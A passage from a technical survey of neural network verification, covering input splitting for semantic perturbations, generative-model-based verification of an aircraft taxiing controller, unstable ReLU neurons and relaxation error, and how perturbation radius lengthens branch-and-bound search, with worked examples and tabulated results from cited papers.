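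Input splitting benefits from fixed inputs without modification. Their range is zero, so neither the longest-edge rule nor the range-weighted score that Lemesle and colleagues use in PyRAT ever chooses them. If an attacker can repaint only a 3-by-3 patch of an MNIST image, the query has nine free pixels. Assuming they contribute equally, halving one pixel's range narrows the interval of a first-layer neuron that takes the whole patch as input by 1/18, or 5.6%, compared with 0.064% when all 784 pixels are free. A rule that tries every split needs 18 trial bounds instead of 1,568. If the patch can lie anywhere, the verifier can run one such query for each of its 676 positions.

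### One parameter behind every pixel

Making a photograph brighter changes every pixel, but one number determines all the changes. A box around the changed images loses this link because it lets each pixel vary separately. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) keeps the link with a method called Semantify-NN, which adds layers in front of the classifier that compute the changed image from the parameters of the change. These parameters are the combined network's only inputs, and an ordinary verifier can split their ranges.

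For brightness, the new value of pixel *i* is *xᵢ* + *b*, clipped to stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Two ReLUs compute it exactly:

ReLU(*xᵢ* + *b*) − ReLU(*xᵢ* + *b* − 1).

The original pixels *xᵢ* are now constants in the layer, and *b* is the only input. Other changes to an image need different layers.

| Change | Free parameters | How the verifier handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 2 | one ReLU layer, with (1 + *c*)*xᵢ* + *b* in place of *xᵢ* + *b* |
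| Hue, saturation or lightness | 1 each | one ReLU layer, because each colour channel is piecewise linear in the parameter |
| Rotation | 1 | a layer with a strongly nonlinear function of the angle |
| Translation | 2, whole numbers of pixels | tries every shift |
| Covering a square | 3, for position and size | tries every square |

As an example, take a 784-pixel image whose values all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and let *b* range over [−0.1, 0.1]. Let *A* be the average of the 392 pixels in the left half minus 0.5, and let *B* be the same for the right half. Both are zero on the original image. The classifier's margin is

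*f* = 0.04 + ReLU(*A*) − ReLU(*B*),

and the property is *f* > 0.

If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the property is false. Brightening only the right half gives *A* = 0 and *B* = 0.1, so *f* = −0.06. Changing the brightness of the whole image can't produce that input, so this counterexample doesn't show that the property fails under brightness changes.

The extra layer adds 1,568 ReLUs, all of them stable because *xᵢ* + *b* always stays between 0 and 1. Bound propagation therefore expresses both averages in terms of the single input, which gives *A* = *B* = *b*. The two original ReLUs are still unstable, and the triangle relaxation allows their outputs to differ at *b* = 0, which gives a lower bound of 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. Splitting the range of *b* in half makes both neurons stable, off in one half and on in the other. The bound is then 0.04 in each half, which completes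 the proof after three bound computations.

Most pixels in a real MNIST image are exactly 0, so clipping matters. But all the black pixels reach the clipping point at *b* = 0, so a single cut there also stabilises hundreds of neurons in the extra layer.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much the extra layers and the cuts each contribute. They used a network with six layers of 2,048 neurons that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. For each of 200 images, they searched for the largest change in lightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, that they could prove harmless, then averaged the results.

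| Method | Largest proved change in lightness |
|---|---|
| Pixel ball, with one radius for all pixels | 0.00043 |
| Pixel box, with a separate range for each pixel | 0.001 |
| Extra layers, no cuts | 0.047 |
| Extra layers, with the lightness range cut into parts | 0.244 |

A grid search found misclassified images at 0.263 on average, so the last method could have proved little more than it did. Most of the improvement came from tracking how the pixels vary together. Splitting the range into parts then multiplied the result by about five, and the colour changes needed only a few parts.

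The way a query is written can therefore raise its free dimension. MetaRoom, another competition benchmark, models a camera that moves forward by up to 10^-5 metres or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. The movement has one parameter, but the benchmark gives verifiers only a lower and an upper limit for each of the 5,376 pixel values. Five tools still settled at least 95 of its 100 instances, perhaps because such tiny movements keep those limits very close together.

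### Images from a generative model

No simple formula describes how fog, tyre marks and worn paint change an image. A generative model can take the place of a formula, because it is a network that turns a few numbers into an image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with a network used to steer a taxiing aircraft. The network reads an 8-by-16 greyscale image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A fixed formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

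The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay on the runway. This concerns the aircraft's position, and no box in the 128-pixel space contains exactly the images that look like a runway. Even splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2^128 cells, about 3.4 × 10^38. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise notes that engineers often define safety properties by a system's state, not its images.

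Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 simulated images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables, which have no preset meaning and account for differences such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to the controller left four quantities free to vary. They divided position and heading into 128 ranges each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search that split the four inputs found the smallest and largest steering angle to within 10^-4. By combining these steering ranges with the equations of motion, they proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

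The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. The researchers narrowed the range of the latent variables because extreme values produced unrealistic images. To check coverage, they found the closest image the generator can make to each training image. In the worst match, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off. Adding independent camera noise to the generated images would make all 128 pixels free to vary again.

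This network became a competition benchmark called LinearizeNN, in which the output must stay close to a linear approximation. Six tools settled all 60 instances in 2025. One of them, SobolBox, samples points and computes no sound bounds. With only four quantities free to vary, sampling can cover a region well enough to guess the answer correctly without proving it.

The cGAN benchmark has five free quantities, a distance and four noise values. A generator uses them to draw a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property to verify is that the estimate roughly matches the input distance. Images are up to 64 by 64 pixels, and the networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT settled all 21 instances. On CIFAR-100, where every input is free, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200. The comparison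 overstates the effect of free dimension, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out easy images and the cGAN queries use small input ranges.

### Choosing how far to step

With one free parameter, input splitting means covering an interval with pieces short enough to verify. Repeated halving finds these pieces by trial and error. If the verifier succeeds only on pieces no longer than 1/64 of the interval, it makes 127 attempts, 63 of which fail.

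In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) predict where to split the parameter's range instead of halving it. Their system, VeeP, starts at the original image and moves along the range, using the results of earlier steps to choose the next one. It uses an existing tool, GPUPoly, to bound the network on each piece.

1. VeeP runs the network once at the point where the proved range ends. This gives the exact margin there, meaning the correct label's lead over the others.
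2. It uses that margin and the two previous steps to fit a curve for the computed margin over a step of length δ, of the form *p* + *q*e^(*r*δ).
3. It fits a second curve, *v*δe^(−*w*δ), for the speed of the proof, meaning the length proved per unit of time. Short steps waste bound computations, and long steps take GPUPoly longer.
4. It takes the fastest step whose predicted margin is positive. The speed peaks at δ = 1/*w*, so VeeP uses that length if the margin allows it and a shorter one if not.
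5. If the proof succeeds, VeeP moves on to the next piece. If it fails, VeeP tries a shorter step from the same place.

In one brightness query on an ImageNet photograph, with a target of 0.2, VeeP takes preset steps of 0.0001 and 0.001 and then chooses a step of 0.0028. It would need about 70 more steps of that size to reach the target. VeeP stops when it reaches the target or when a step of 10^-5 fails. If that step fails, it assumes that a counterexample lies just beyond the range it has proved. Its proofs are sound, but the assumed counterexample may not exist, so VeeP is not strictly a complete verifier.

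Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen set each target at the nearest misclassified image that a grid search could find, so VeeP had to prove almost the whole safe range. With a time limit of 90 minutes for most queries, VeeP proved 96% of that range on average and took 29 minutes. Repeated halving proved 74% in 54 minutes, and cutting the range into equal parts proved 73% in 62 minutes. Without a time limit, on two networks and two kinds of change, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as equal parts. It took only 1.2 times as long as an idealised method that knew the best step in advance, so better prediction could save little time. Further speedups would have to come mainly from tighter or faster bounds.

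### Large networks and extra parameters

When only a few quantities can vary, the number of pieces is limited, but the verifier must still bound the whole network on each piece. The results for VeeP show how much this can affect the difficulty of verification.

| Network | Neurons | Free parameters | Share of range proved, VeeP | Share of range proved, halving | VeeP's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
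| Convolutional, MNIST | 88,000 | brightness | 100% | 100% | 0.5 min, 1 GPU |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 88,000 | brightness, contrast | 99% | 98% | 26 min, 1 GPU |
| ResNetTiny, CIFAR-10 | 311,000 | brightness | 100% | 100% | 8 min, 1 GPU |
| ResNetTiny, CIFAR-10 | 311,000 | brightness, contrast | 96% | 49% | 73 min, 8 GPUs |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 600,000 | brightness | 92% | 6% | 130 min, 8 GPUs |

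On the MNIST network, letting contrast vary as well as brightness made verification take about 50 times as long, although the target range for each parameter was slightly smaller. An increase of this size is unsurprising, because if n pieces cover the range of one parameter, covering the combined range of two takes roughly n² pieces.

AlexNet has only one free parameter, yet it needed the most computation of the five. A large network is slow to bound, and the errors from its many neurons add up. The provable margin therefore falls quickly as a step gets longer, so the steps have to be short. Splitting neurons is not an obvious remedy, because all the unstable neurons depend on the same parameter, as in the earlier example of 32 neurons on one input.

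The extra layers can also make verification harder. The taxiing generator has 1,024 ReLUs of its own, any of which may be unstable, and its designers kept it small so that their verifier could handle it. For ImageNet photographs, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that the layers for hue, saturation and lightness would need over 60 gigabytes in their original form. Most of the weights are zero, so they stored only the nonzero ones.

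### Rotation

Rotation has one free parameter, like brightness, but is much harder to verify. As the angle changes, each pixel of the rotated image draws on different pixels of the original. The weight of any one original pixel is zero at most angles and rises as high as 1 within a narrow range, so linear bounds on it are loose. The extra layer therefore adds a large relaxation error before the image reaches the classifier.

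Geometry also makes rotation harder to verify than brightness changes with a single pass of linear bounds. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that if one pass verifies the label for a set of images, it also verifies the label for every weighted average of those images. Changing the brightness without clipping moves an image along a straight line in pixel space, which contains all such averages, but rotation moves it along a curve, and averages of points on a curve generally lie off it. An upright 1 averaged with the same 1 turned through 90 degrees, for example, looks like a faint plus sign. If the network doesn't label that image as a 1, no single pass can verify the whole range of angles, even if the network labels every rotated 1 correctly.

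Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces brings the images in each piece closer together, but Mohapatra and colleagues found that MNIST and CIFAR-10 needed about 40,000 pieces. They reduced the computation by using one relaxation for many pieces. For each neuron, the verifier computes a separate interval on each of 100 slices of a half-degree range, merges the intervals into one, and builds one relaxation from it. The merged interval is tighter than one computed for the whole half-degree, and the verifier does the most computationally demanding part of the calculation once instead of 100 times.

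On a small convolutional MNIST network, this raised the average verified rotation from 0.17 degrees to 43.3, close to the 48.0 at which a grid search found errors. On a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, it raised the average from 0.006 degrees to 14.8. The grid search found no errors on that network until 37.5 degrees, so the true limit lies between 14.8 and 37.5.

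## How a larger radius makes neurons unstable

For a fixed network and centre image, a larger radius leaves the verifier with more unstable neurons, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake saw on MNIST. Most of the effect follows from an inequality about a single neuron, and the rest arises because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next.

### The radius at which a neuron becomes unstable

Take a neuron in the first layer with weights *w₁*, …, *w_d*, and let *z₀* be its pre-activation at the centre of the ball. Moving coordinate *i* by δ*ᵢ* changes the pre-activation by *wᵢ*δ*ᵢ*. In an l-infinity ball every δ*ᵢ* can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The pre-activation therefore rises most when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction that its weight favours. The total rise is ε(|*w₁*| + … + |*w_d*|). The sum in brackets is the l1 norm of the weights,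 written ‖*w*‖₁. The largest fall has the same size, so the pre-activation ranges over exactly

*z₀* − ε‖*w*‖₁ ≤ *z* ≤ *z₀* + ε‖*w*‖₁.

The neuron is unstable when this interval has zero strictly inside it, which happens when

ε > |*z₀*| / ‖*w*‖₁.

The right-hand side is the neuron's threshold radius, the l-infinity distance from the centre to the hyperplane where the neuron switches. Doubling all the weights and the constant leaves it unchanged, because both *z₀* and ‖*w*‖₁ double. The l1 norm tends to grow with the number of inputs, which is one way that input dimension affects the threshold radius.

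The l1 norm appears here because the region is an l-infinity ball. In an l2 ball, the straight-line length of the change is at most ε, and in an l1 ball, the sum of the absolute changes is at most ε. Each ball has a matching norm for the weights, called the dual norm. The last column of the table gives the threshold for a neuron with weights 3 and −4 and a centre value of 1.4.

| Region | Largest change in *z* | Input change that produces it | Threshold radius |
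|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity ball | ε × sum of the \|*wᵢ*\| | every coordinate moves by ε | 1.4/7 = 0.2 |
| l2 ball | ε × square root of the sum of the *wᵢ*² | the input moves along the weight vector | 1.4/5 = 0.28 |
| l1 ball | ε × largest \|*wᵢ*\| | only the coordinate with the largest weight moves | 1.4/4 = 0.35 |

Image queries often also require each pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only get brighter. The region is then a box with sides of different lengths. Zhou and colleagues prove the l-infinity formula for such general boxes, where each coordinate has its own midpoint and half-length.

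### Five neurons

A small network shows how unstable neurons accumulate. It has two inputs, both between −ε and ε. Neurons A, B and C receive the inputs, and neurons D and E receive their outputs.

- A: *z* = *x₁* + *x₂* − 0.2
- B: *z* = *x₁* − *x₂* − 0.4
- C: *z* = *x₁* − *x₂* + 0.6
- D: *z* = 0.8 − ReLU(A) − ReLU(B)
- E: *z* = 0.2 + ReLU(C) − ReLU(B)

The weight vectors of A, B and C each have an l1 norm of 2, so their thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For D and E, the threshold a verifier finds depends on how it computes the bounds. The table lists the true radius above which each neuron is unstable, followed by the radii computed with the triangle relaxation and interval arithmetic.

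| Neuron | Really switches above | Unstable by triangle bounds above | Unstable by interval bounds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| E | never | 0.6 | 0.3 |

*U* at a given radius is the number of thresholds below that radius, so it rises in steps:

| Radius | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
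|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that really switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| *U*, triangle bounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| *U*, interval bounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A real network has thousands of thresholds, and *U* rises steeply where many of them are close together. The number of neurons that actually switch never falls as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. The computed count almost always behaves the same way, but bound propagation with heuristic slopes can occasionally give a lower count at a larger radius, for the same reason that halving a box sometimes loosens a bound.

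Below a radius of 0.1 the example has no unstable neurons. The network is then a single linear function on the whole ball. Every ReLU network has such a radius, unless some pre-activation is exactly zero at the centre. While all the earlier neurons are stable, a deeper neuron's pre-activation is linear in the input, and its gradient at the centre, *g*, plays the part of the weights. Its threshold is |*z₀*|/‖*g*‖₁. Below the smallest of these values over all the neurons, a single pass of bound propagation gives the exact minimum,

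*f*(*a*) − ε‖∇*f*(*a*)‖₁,

where ∇*f*(*a*) is the gradient of the output at the centre. If this number is positive, the property holds. If not, the corner of the ball where *f* reaches it is a counterexample, so the verifier needs no search either way. In a network with thousands of neurons, at least one usually lies very close to switching, so the radius at which this stops working is tiny.

Interval arithmetic can be loose even when every neuron is stable. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one input *x*, between 0 and 1, feeds two neurons that compute 2 + *x* and 2 − *x*. Both neurons are always active and their sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5.

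### How instability spreads from layer to layer

Neuron D shows how unstable neurons in one layer loosen the bounds in the next. The outputs of A and B can't both be large, because A needs a large *x₂* and B needs a small one. Above a radius of 0.2, the true minimum of D is 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.5. The triangle relaxation lets B's output be positive at the input where A's output is largest, so the computed minimum is 1.2 − 3ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the verifier counts D as unstable although D is on for every input in the ball.

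E does not switch at any radius. C's pre-activation is always exactly 1 more than B's, so ReLU(C) is at least as large as ReLU(B), and E never falls below 0.2. Once both B and C are unstable, though, the relaxation captures only part of this relationship. The computed lower bound on E is then 0.7 − ε − 0.06/ε, which is negative when ε exceeds 0.6.

In a deeper network, D and E would have their own triangles, which would loosen the bounds of the next layer. Only the first layer is free of this effect. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) notes that when the region is a box, even interval arithmetic gives the tightest possible bounds in that layer.

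Xiao and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in each layer of an MNIST network with hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1. The table gives the average count per image. The middle column uses a version of interval arithmetic that cancels terms across neurons that are always on, which fixes the 2 + *x* and 2 − *x* example.

| Hidden layer | Linear programs | Interval arithmetic with cancelling | Plain interval arithmetic |
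|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 185.3 | 186.0 | 188.4 |
| 3 | 31.7 | 43.4 | 70.0 |

The three methods give the same number of unstable neurons in the first layer and nearly the same number in the second. In the third, plain interval arithmetic gives more than twice as many as the linear programs. The linear programs use the triangle relaxation, so their counts may also be too high.

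### Neurons that switch and neurons that only might

*U* can thus be larger than the number of neurons that actually switch, and the difference depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are. If the verifier splits on a neuron that never switches, one of the two cases contains no inputs.

Finding the exact number that switch is itself NP-complete, as *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, points out. It therefore brackets the number from both sides. For a lower limit, it runs 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image through the network and counts the neurons that change state. For an upper limit, it uses interval arithmetic. The networks were seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifiers from certified training, which includes computed bounds in the training objective so that the finished network is easier to verify. At a radius of 2/255, the results for three of the methods were:

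| Training method | Neurons seen to switch | Neurons unstable by interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% |

IBP trains directly on interval bounds, and for its network the limits on the number of unstable neurons from interval arithmetic and from random samples are close. The newer methods constrain the network less and reach higher accuracy, but the gap between the two limits is wider. On the MTL-IBP network, more than half of the neurons that interval arithmetic counts as unstable may never switch. The true share is probably lower, because random samples miss some switches. A first-layer neuron reaches its extreme value only at one corner of the box, and a random perturbation of thousands of pixel values almost never lands near a given corner.

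Tighter bounds can remove a neuron from *U* only if it never switches within the region. If a neuron does switch, the verifier can make it stable only by considering a smaller part of the region. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses this in a verifier that identifies which neurons are stable within each subproblem, given the neuron states that the search has already fixed, and uses them to simplify the rest of that branch.

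### Taller triangles

A larger radius also increases the error at neurons that are already unstable. The largest error at a neuron is the height of its triangle, −*ul*/(*u* − *l*). For a first-layer neuron on an l-infinity ball, write *s* for ‖*w*‖₁ and substitute *l* = *z₀* − ε*s* and *u* = *z₀* + ε*s*. The height becomes

½(ε*s* − *z₀*²/(ε*s*)).

If the interval is centred on zero, *z₀* = 0 and the triangle's height is ε*s*/2, a quarter of the interval's width, so doubling the radius doubles the error. If *z₀* is not zero, the height is zero when the radius reaches the neuron's threshold, then grows proportionally faster than the radius. For example, doubling the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the height of neuron A's triangle by 2.5, from 0.15 to 0.375. Neurons B and C also become unstable in this range, and the total height of the three triangles rises from 0.15 to 0.85.

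The triangle's height lies between half of the smaller of *u* and |*l*| and its full value. A neuron with bounds −0.1 and 10 therefore has a triangle less than 0.1 high, although its interval is more than 10 wide. So a neuron whose interval only just crosses zero loosens the bound only slightly, even though it counts fully towards *U*. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses this during training by penalising neurons according to how far their bounds are from being stable. It observes that pushing one bound closer to zero may tighten the relaxation even if the neuron stays unstable.

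In deeper layers the intervals widen faster than the radius, as D's did, so the triangles there grow faster still. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that longer steps take longer to bound, because this growing error triggers extra refinement on large enough networks or ranges.

### What training does to the count

The threshold formula suggests two ways to keep neurons stable: move their centre values away from zero, or shrink the l1 norm of their weights. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, already encourages a smaller norm. Xiao and colleagues explain why using a purely linear network. A perturbation can raise its output by up to ε‖*w*‖₁, so the network has to keep that norm small to withstand perturbations.

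"Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability" adds an l1 penalty on the weights to adversarial training. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, adversarial training alone left an average of 1,518 of 4,804 neurons unstable, measured on 100 images. The penalty reduced the average to 505, and then removing ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off reduced it to 278. The paper's main proposal, RS loss, adds the term −tanh(1 + *ul*) for each neuron, where *l* and *u* are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. The term is lowest when both bounds are far from zero with the same sign, and highest when they are far from zero with opposite signs. RS loss cut the average to 101, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 98.94% to 98.68%.

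Their networks without RS loss averaged 278 unstable neurons at a radius of 0.1, 198 at 0.2 and 161 at 0.3. These results do not necessarily contradict the link between radius and instability. They trained a separate network for each radius, so the counts mix the effect of the radius with the effect of training for it. Training for a larger radius does not always lower the count. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) also trained a separate network for each radius, using l2 balls, and the networks trained for larger radii had more unstable neurons during training. They suggest that a larger radius forces the network to draw a more complicated boundary between the classes, which takes more linear pieces. *CTBENCH* likewise found that a larger training radius did not necessarily reduce the number of neurons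 that switch.

To see the effect of the radius alone, the network has to stay the same. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, report such a sweep. They trained each MNIST network for a radius of 0.3 and then verified it with α,β-CROWN at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on 1,000 test images. They compared four training methods:

- TRADES and Madry, two standard forms of adversarial training.
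- RS loss.
- Their own method, neuron behaviour consistency (NBC). During training it searches near each image for a perturbed copy that changes the neurons' behaviour as much as possible, and penalises the network for the difference. It measures that difference by comparing each layer's pre-activations on the two images, so it never has to compute bounds.

The small network in the table has the same three layer sizes as the one Xiao and colleagues used, with 4,804 ReLUs in all. The large one has six hidden layers and about 48,000 ReLUs. The figures are average percentages of stable neurons.

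| Network and training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, TRADES | 72.0 | 34.8 | 6.2 |
| Small, Madry | 84.7 | 65.7 | 40.7 |
| Small, RS loss | 68.0 | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Small, NBC | 84.7 | 64.5 | 47.8 |
| Large, TRADES | 78.4 | 17.2 | 0.1 |
| Large, Madry | 69.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Large, RS loss | 48.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Large, NBC | 92.1 | 68.7 | 52.5 |

The share of stable neurons falls with the radius in every row. On the small TRADES network, the number of unstable neurons *U* rises from about 1,350 at a radius of 0.1 to 3,130 at 0.2 and 4,510 at 0.3. With the same training method, the large network has a slightly larger share of stable neurons at 0.1 but loses almost all of them by 0.2. Loose bounds accumulating over six hidden layers instead of three could explain this, but the large network is also wider, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop is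 due to depth. The counts are based on computed bounds, so they include neurons that never switch.

The pattern on CIFAR-10 is the same. A small TRADES network had 79.3% of its neurons stable at a radius of 2/255, 48.9% at 4/255, 23.4% at 6/255 and 10.1% at 8/255. In the corresponding NBC network, the share fell from 91.6% to 57.7% over the same range. This greater stability came with lower accuracy, as the NBC network classified 51.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 59.2% for TRADES.

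Liu and colleagues compared training methods on small CIFAR-10 networks of nearly equal accuracy, about 69% to 70%. They used a radius of 2/255, which lets each colour value change by less than 1% of its full range. The share of stable neurons was 77.6% with NBC, 60.9% with RS loss, 53.0% with TRADES and 50.8% with Madry. A network with ordinary training was more accurate, at 77.6%, but only 5.3% of its neurons were stable.

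## How a larger radius lengthens the search

A verifier needs no splits as long as the error in its computed bound is smaller than the margin, which is the true minimum of *f* over the ball. A larger radius affects both quantities in ways that lengthen the search. The margin cannot rise, because a larger ball contains every input of the smaller one. The error grows, because more neurons become unstable and their triangles get taller.

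The two-neuron network used earlier, *f*(*x*) = 5.5 − ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) − ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), shows how a larger radius can lengthen the search. If both inputs range over [−ε, ε], the true minimum is 5.5 − 2ε, and the triangle relaxation gives 5.5 − 3ε. Up to a radius of about 1.83, one bound computation proves the property. Between 1.83 and 2.75, the property still holds, but activation splitting needs five bound computations to prove it. From 2.75 on, any input with *x₁* = ε is a counterexample. Both neurons are unstable at every radius, so the extra computations do not come from an increase in *U*.

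### Measurements on fixed networks

Liu and colleagues timed α,β-CROWN on the MNIST networks and images for which they counted stable neurons, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The times below are averages in seconds over queries that ended in a proof or a timeout, counting each timeout as 120 seconds.

| Network and training | Proved, ε = 0.1 | Proved, ε = 0.2 | Proved, ε = 0.3 | Time, ε = 0.1 | Time, ε = 0.2 | Time, ε = 0.3 |
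|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, TRADES | 96.6% | 89.5% | 29.4% | 3.5 | 14.1 | 91.5 |
| Small, Madry | 95.0% | 86.7% | 35.5% | 4.5 | 13.1 | 80.0 |
| Small, RS loss | 96.4% | 79.0% | 7.0% | 3.9 | 29.7 | 113.8 |
| Small, NBC | 97.2% | 92.2% | 60.1% | 2.9 | 7.3 | 55.0 |
| Large, TRADES | 94.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 8.9 | 117.5 | 120.0 |
| Large, NBC | 96.6% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 3.9 | 71.9 | 120.0 |

The proved share falls mostly because searches run out of time, since attacks find counterexamples for few of these images. On the large TRADES network at a radius of 0.2, the verifier proved 2.3% of the images, while the network kept 96.1% accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack. The radius at which searches begin to fail depends on the network. The verifier loses most of its proofs between 0.2 and 0.3 on the small TRADES network, and between 0.1 and 0.2 on the large one.

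Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested each image and network at more closely spaced radii, from 0.001 to 0.4, with a one-hour limit. Their timeouts cluster around the radius where the answer changes from proved to violated. They chose the solver SYMPHONY because it can reuse earlier searches, but it is a general-purpose open-source program, so its running times are a poor guide to those of current verifiers.

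The largest comparison covers a narrower range. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, with a one-hour limit per query. The tools' ranking changed with the radius. On MNIST, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, solved far fewer queries than most of the other CPU-based tools at small radii but matched or beat them at the largest radii.

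Two other kinds of radius show the same pattern:

- *FocusBranch* (2026) concerns attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, so the radius is the number of pixels. Its verifier proved 99.8% of the candidate queries at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. The two hardest networks appear only in the three-pixel figure, so the true decline is probably a little steeper.
- *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) concerns global robustness, which compares the network's outputs on any two nearby inputs, wherever they lie, provided the network is confident enough. On a benchmark called HAR, the verifier proved the property at a radius of 0.001 for every confidence threshold from 0.6 up. At 0.01 it ran out of time or memory for thresholds of 0.8 and below.

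In some older results, a larger radius lengthened the search but added little to the total time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports average times of 3.5, 7.3, 5.1 and 5.1 seconds at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, on MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs and a limit of 1,200 seconds. The average number of subproblems rose from 1.9 to 57.3, but this barely affected the totals because a subproblem took little time compared with computing the initial bounds. Each radius also has its own network, trained to withstand that radius, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the radius.

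Verification time can fall again once the radius is large enough to include a counterexample, because an attack may find one before the search begins. On the small CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues trained with TRADES, the average time over all queries was 13.8 seconds at 2/255, 39.3 at 4/255, 49.0 at 6/255 and 45.8 at 8/255. Excluding queries that ended in a counterexample, the average kept rising, from 16.2 to 85.6, 153.2 and 172.7 seconds, close to the 180-second limit. On one Fashion-MNIST network with Madry training, the overall average fell at every step, from 19.3 seconds at 0.1 to 10.4 at 0.3, although the verifier proved almost nothing at any of the three radii. Time may not fall immediately past the critical radius, because counterexamples are scarce there. In the mixed-integer study, a gradient attack with one random start became much less likely to succeed as the distance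 to the nearest counterexample approached the radius.

### Why the search grows

Each additional unstable neuron can at most double the number of neuron cases. Suppose, as in the rough guide used earlier, that each of the *U* unstable neurons lowers the first bound by the same amount *h*, and let *m* be the margin. The first bound is then *m* − *Uh*. To raise it above zero, the verifier has to remove an error of *Uh* − *m*, which takes about *U* − *m*/*h* splits on every branch and produces about 2^(*U* − *m*/*h*) final cases. Because of the margin, the verifier can leave about *m*/*h* of the neurons unsplit on each branch.

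| *U* | Margin *m* | Splits per branch, with *h* = 0.01 | Final cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 | about a million |
| 110 | 0.8 | 30 | about a billion |
| 100 | 0.7 | 30 | about a billion |
| 110 | 0.7 | 40 | about a trillion |

Adding ten unstable neurons has the same effect here as reducing the margin by 0.1. A larger radius also raises *h*, so the same margin offsets fewer unstable neurons. If *h* grows by 10% in the first row, the number of splits rises from 20 to about 27.

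In practice, the search grows far more slowly than 2^*U*. On the small TRADES network, the number of unstable neurons, *U*, rose by about 1,780 between radii of 0.1 and 0.2, yet α,β-CROWN still proved 89.5% of the images robust within two minutes each. The search stays smaller because the verifier usually doesn't need to split a barely unstable neuron, and because many branches have a larger margin than the whole ball.

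*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* shows how large search trees get in practice. For each image, the researchers searched between 0 and 16/255 for a radius at which their baseline verifier had to split, since it immediately either proved the property (at smaller radii) or found a counterexample (at larger ones). The 690 resulting queries used networks with 512 to 6,756 ReLUs, and more than half of the search trees had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems. The baseline solved only 276 of the queries within its 1,000-second limit, so many of the trees would have grown larger with more time.

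The shortest possible proof never gets shorter as the radius grows. In a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation, every solution allowed for a small ball is also allowed for a larger ball with the same centre. A set of neuron splits that proves the property at one radius therefore proves it at every smaller radius, but it may fail at a larger one. Bosman and colleagues point out that a verifier that reuses an old search tree at a larger radius may have to reopen subproblems it had already discarded.

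### Telling the two causes apart

A sweep over radii changes the margin and the error together, so the growth in time does not reveal how much each contributes. Separating them takes a different experiment for each:

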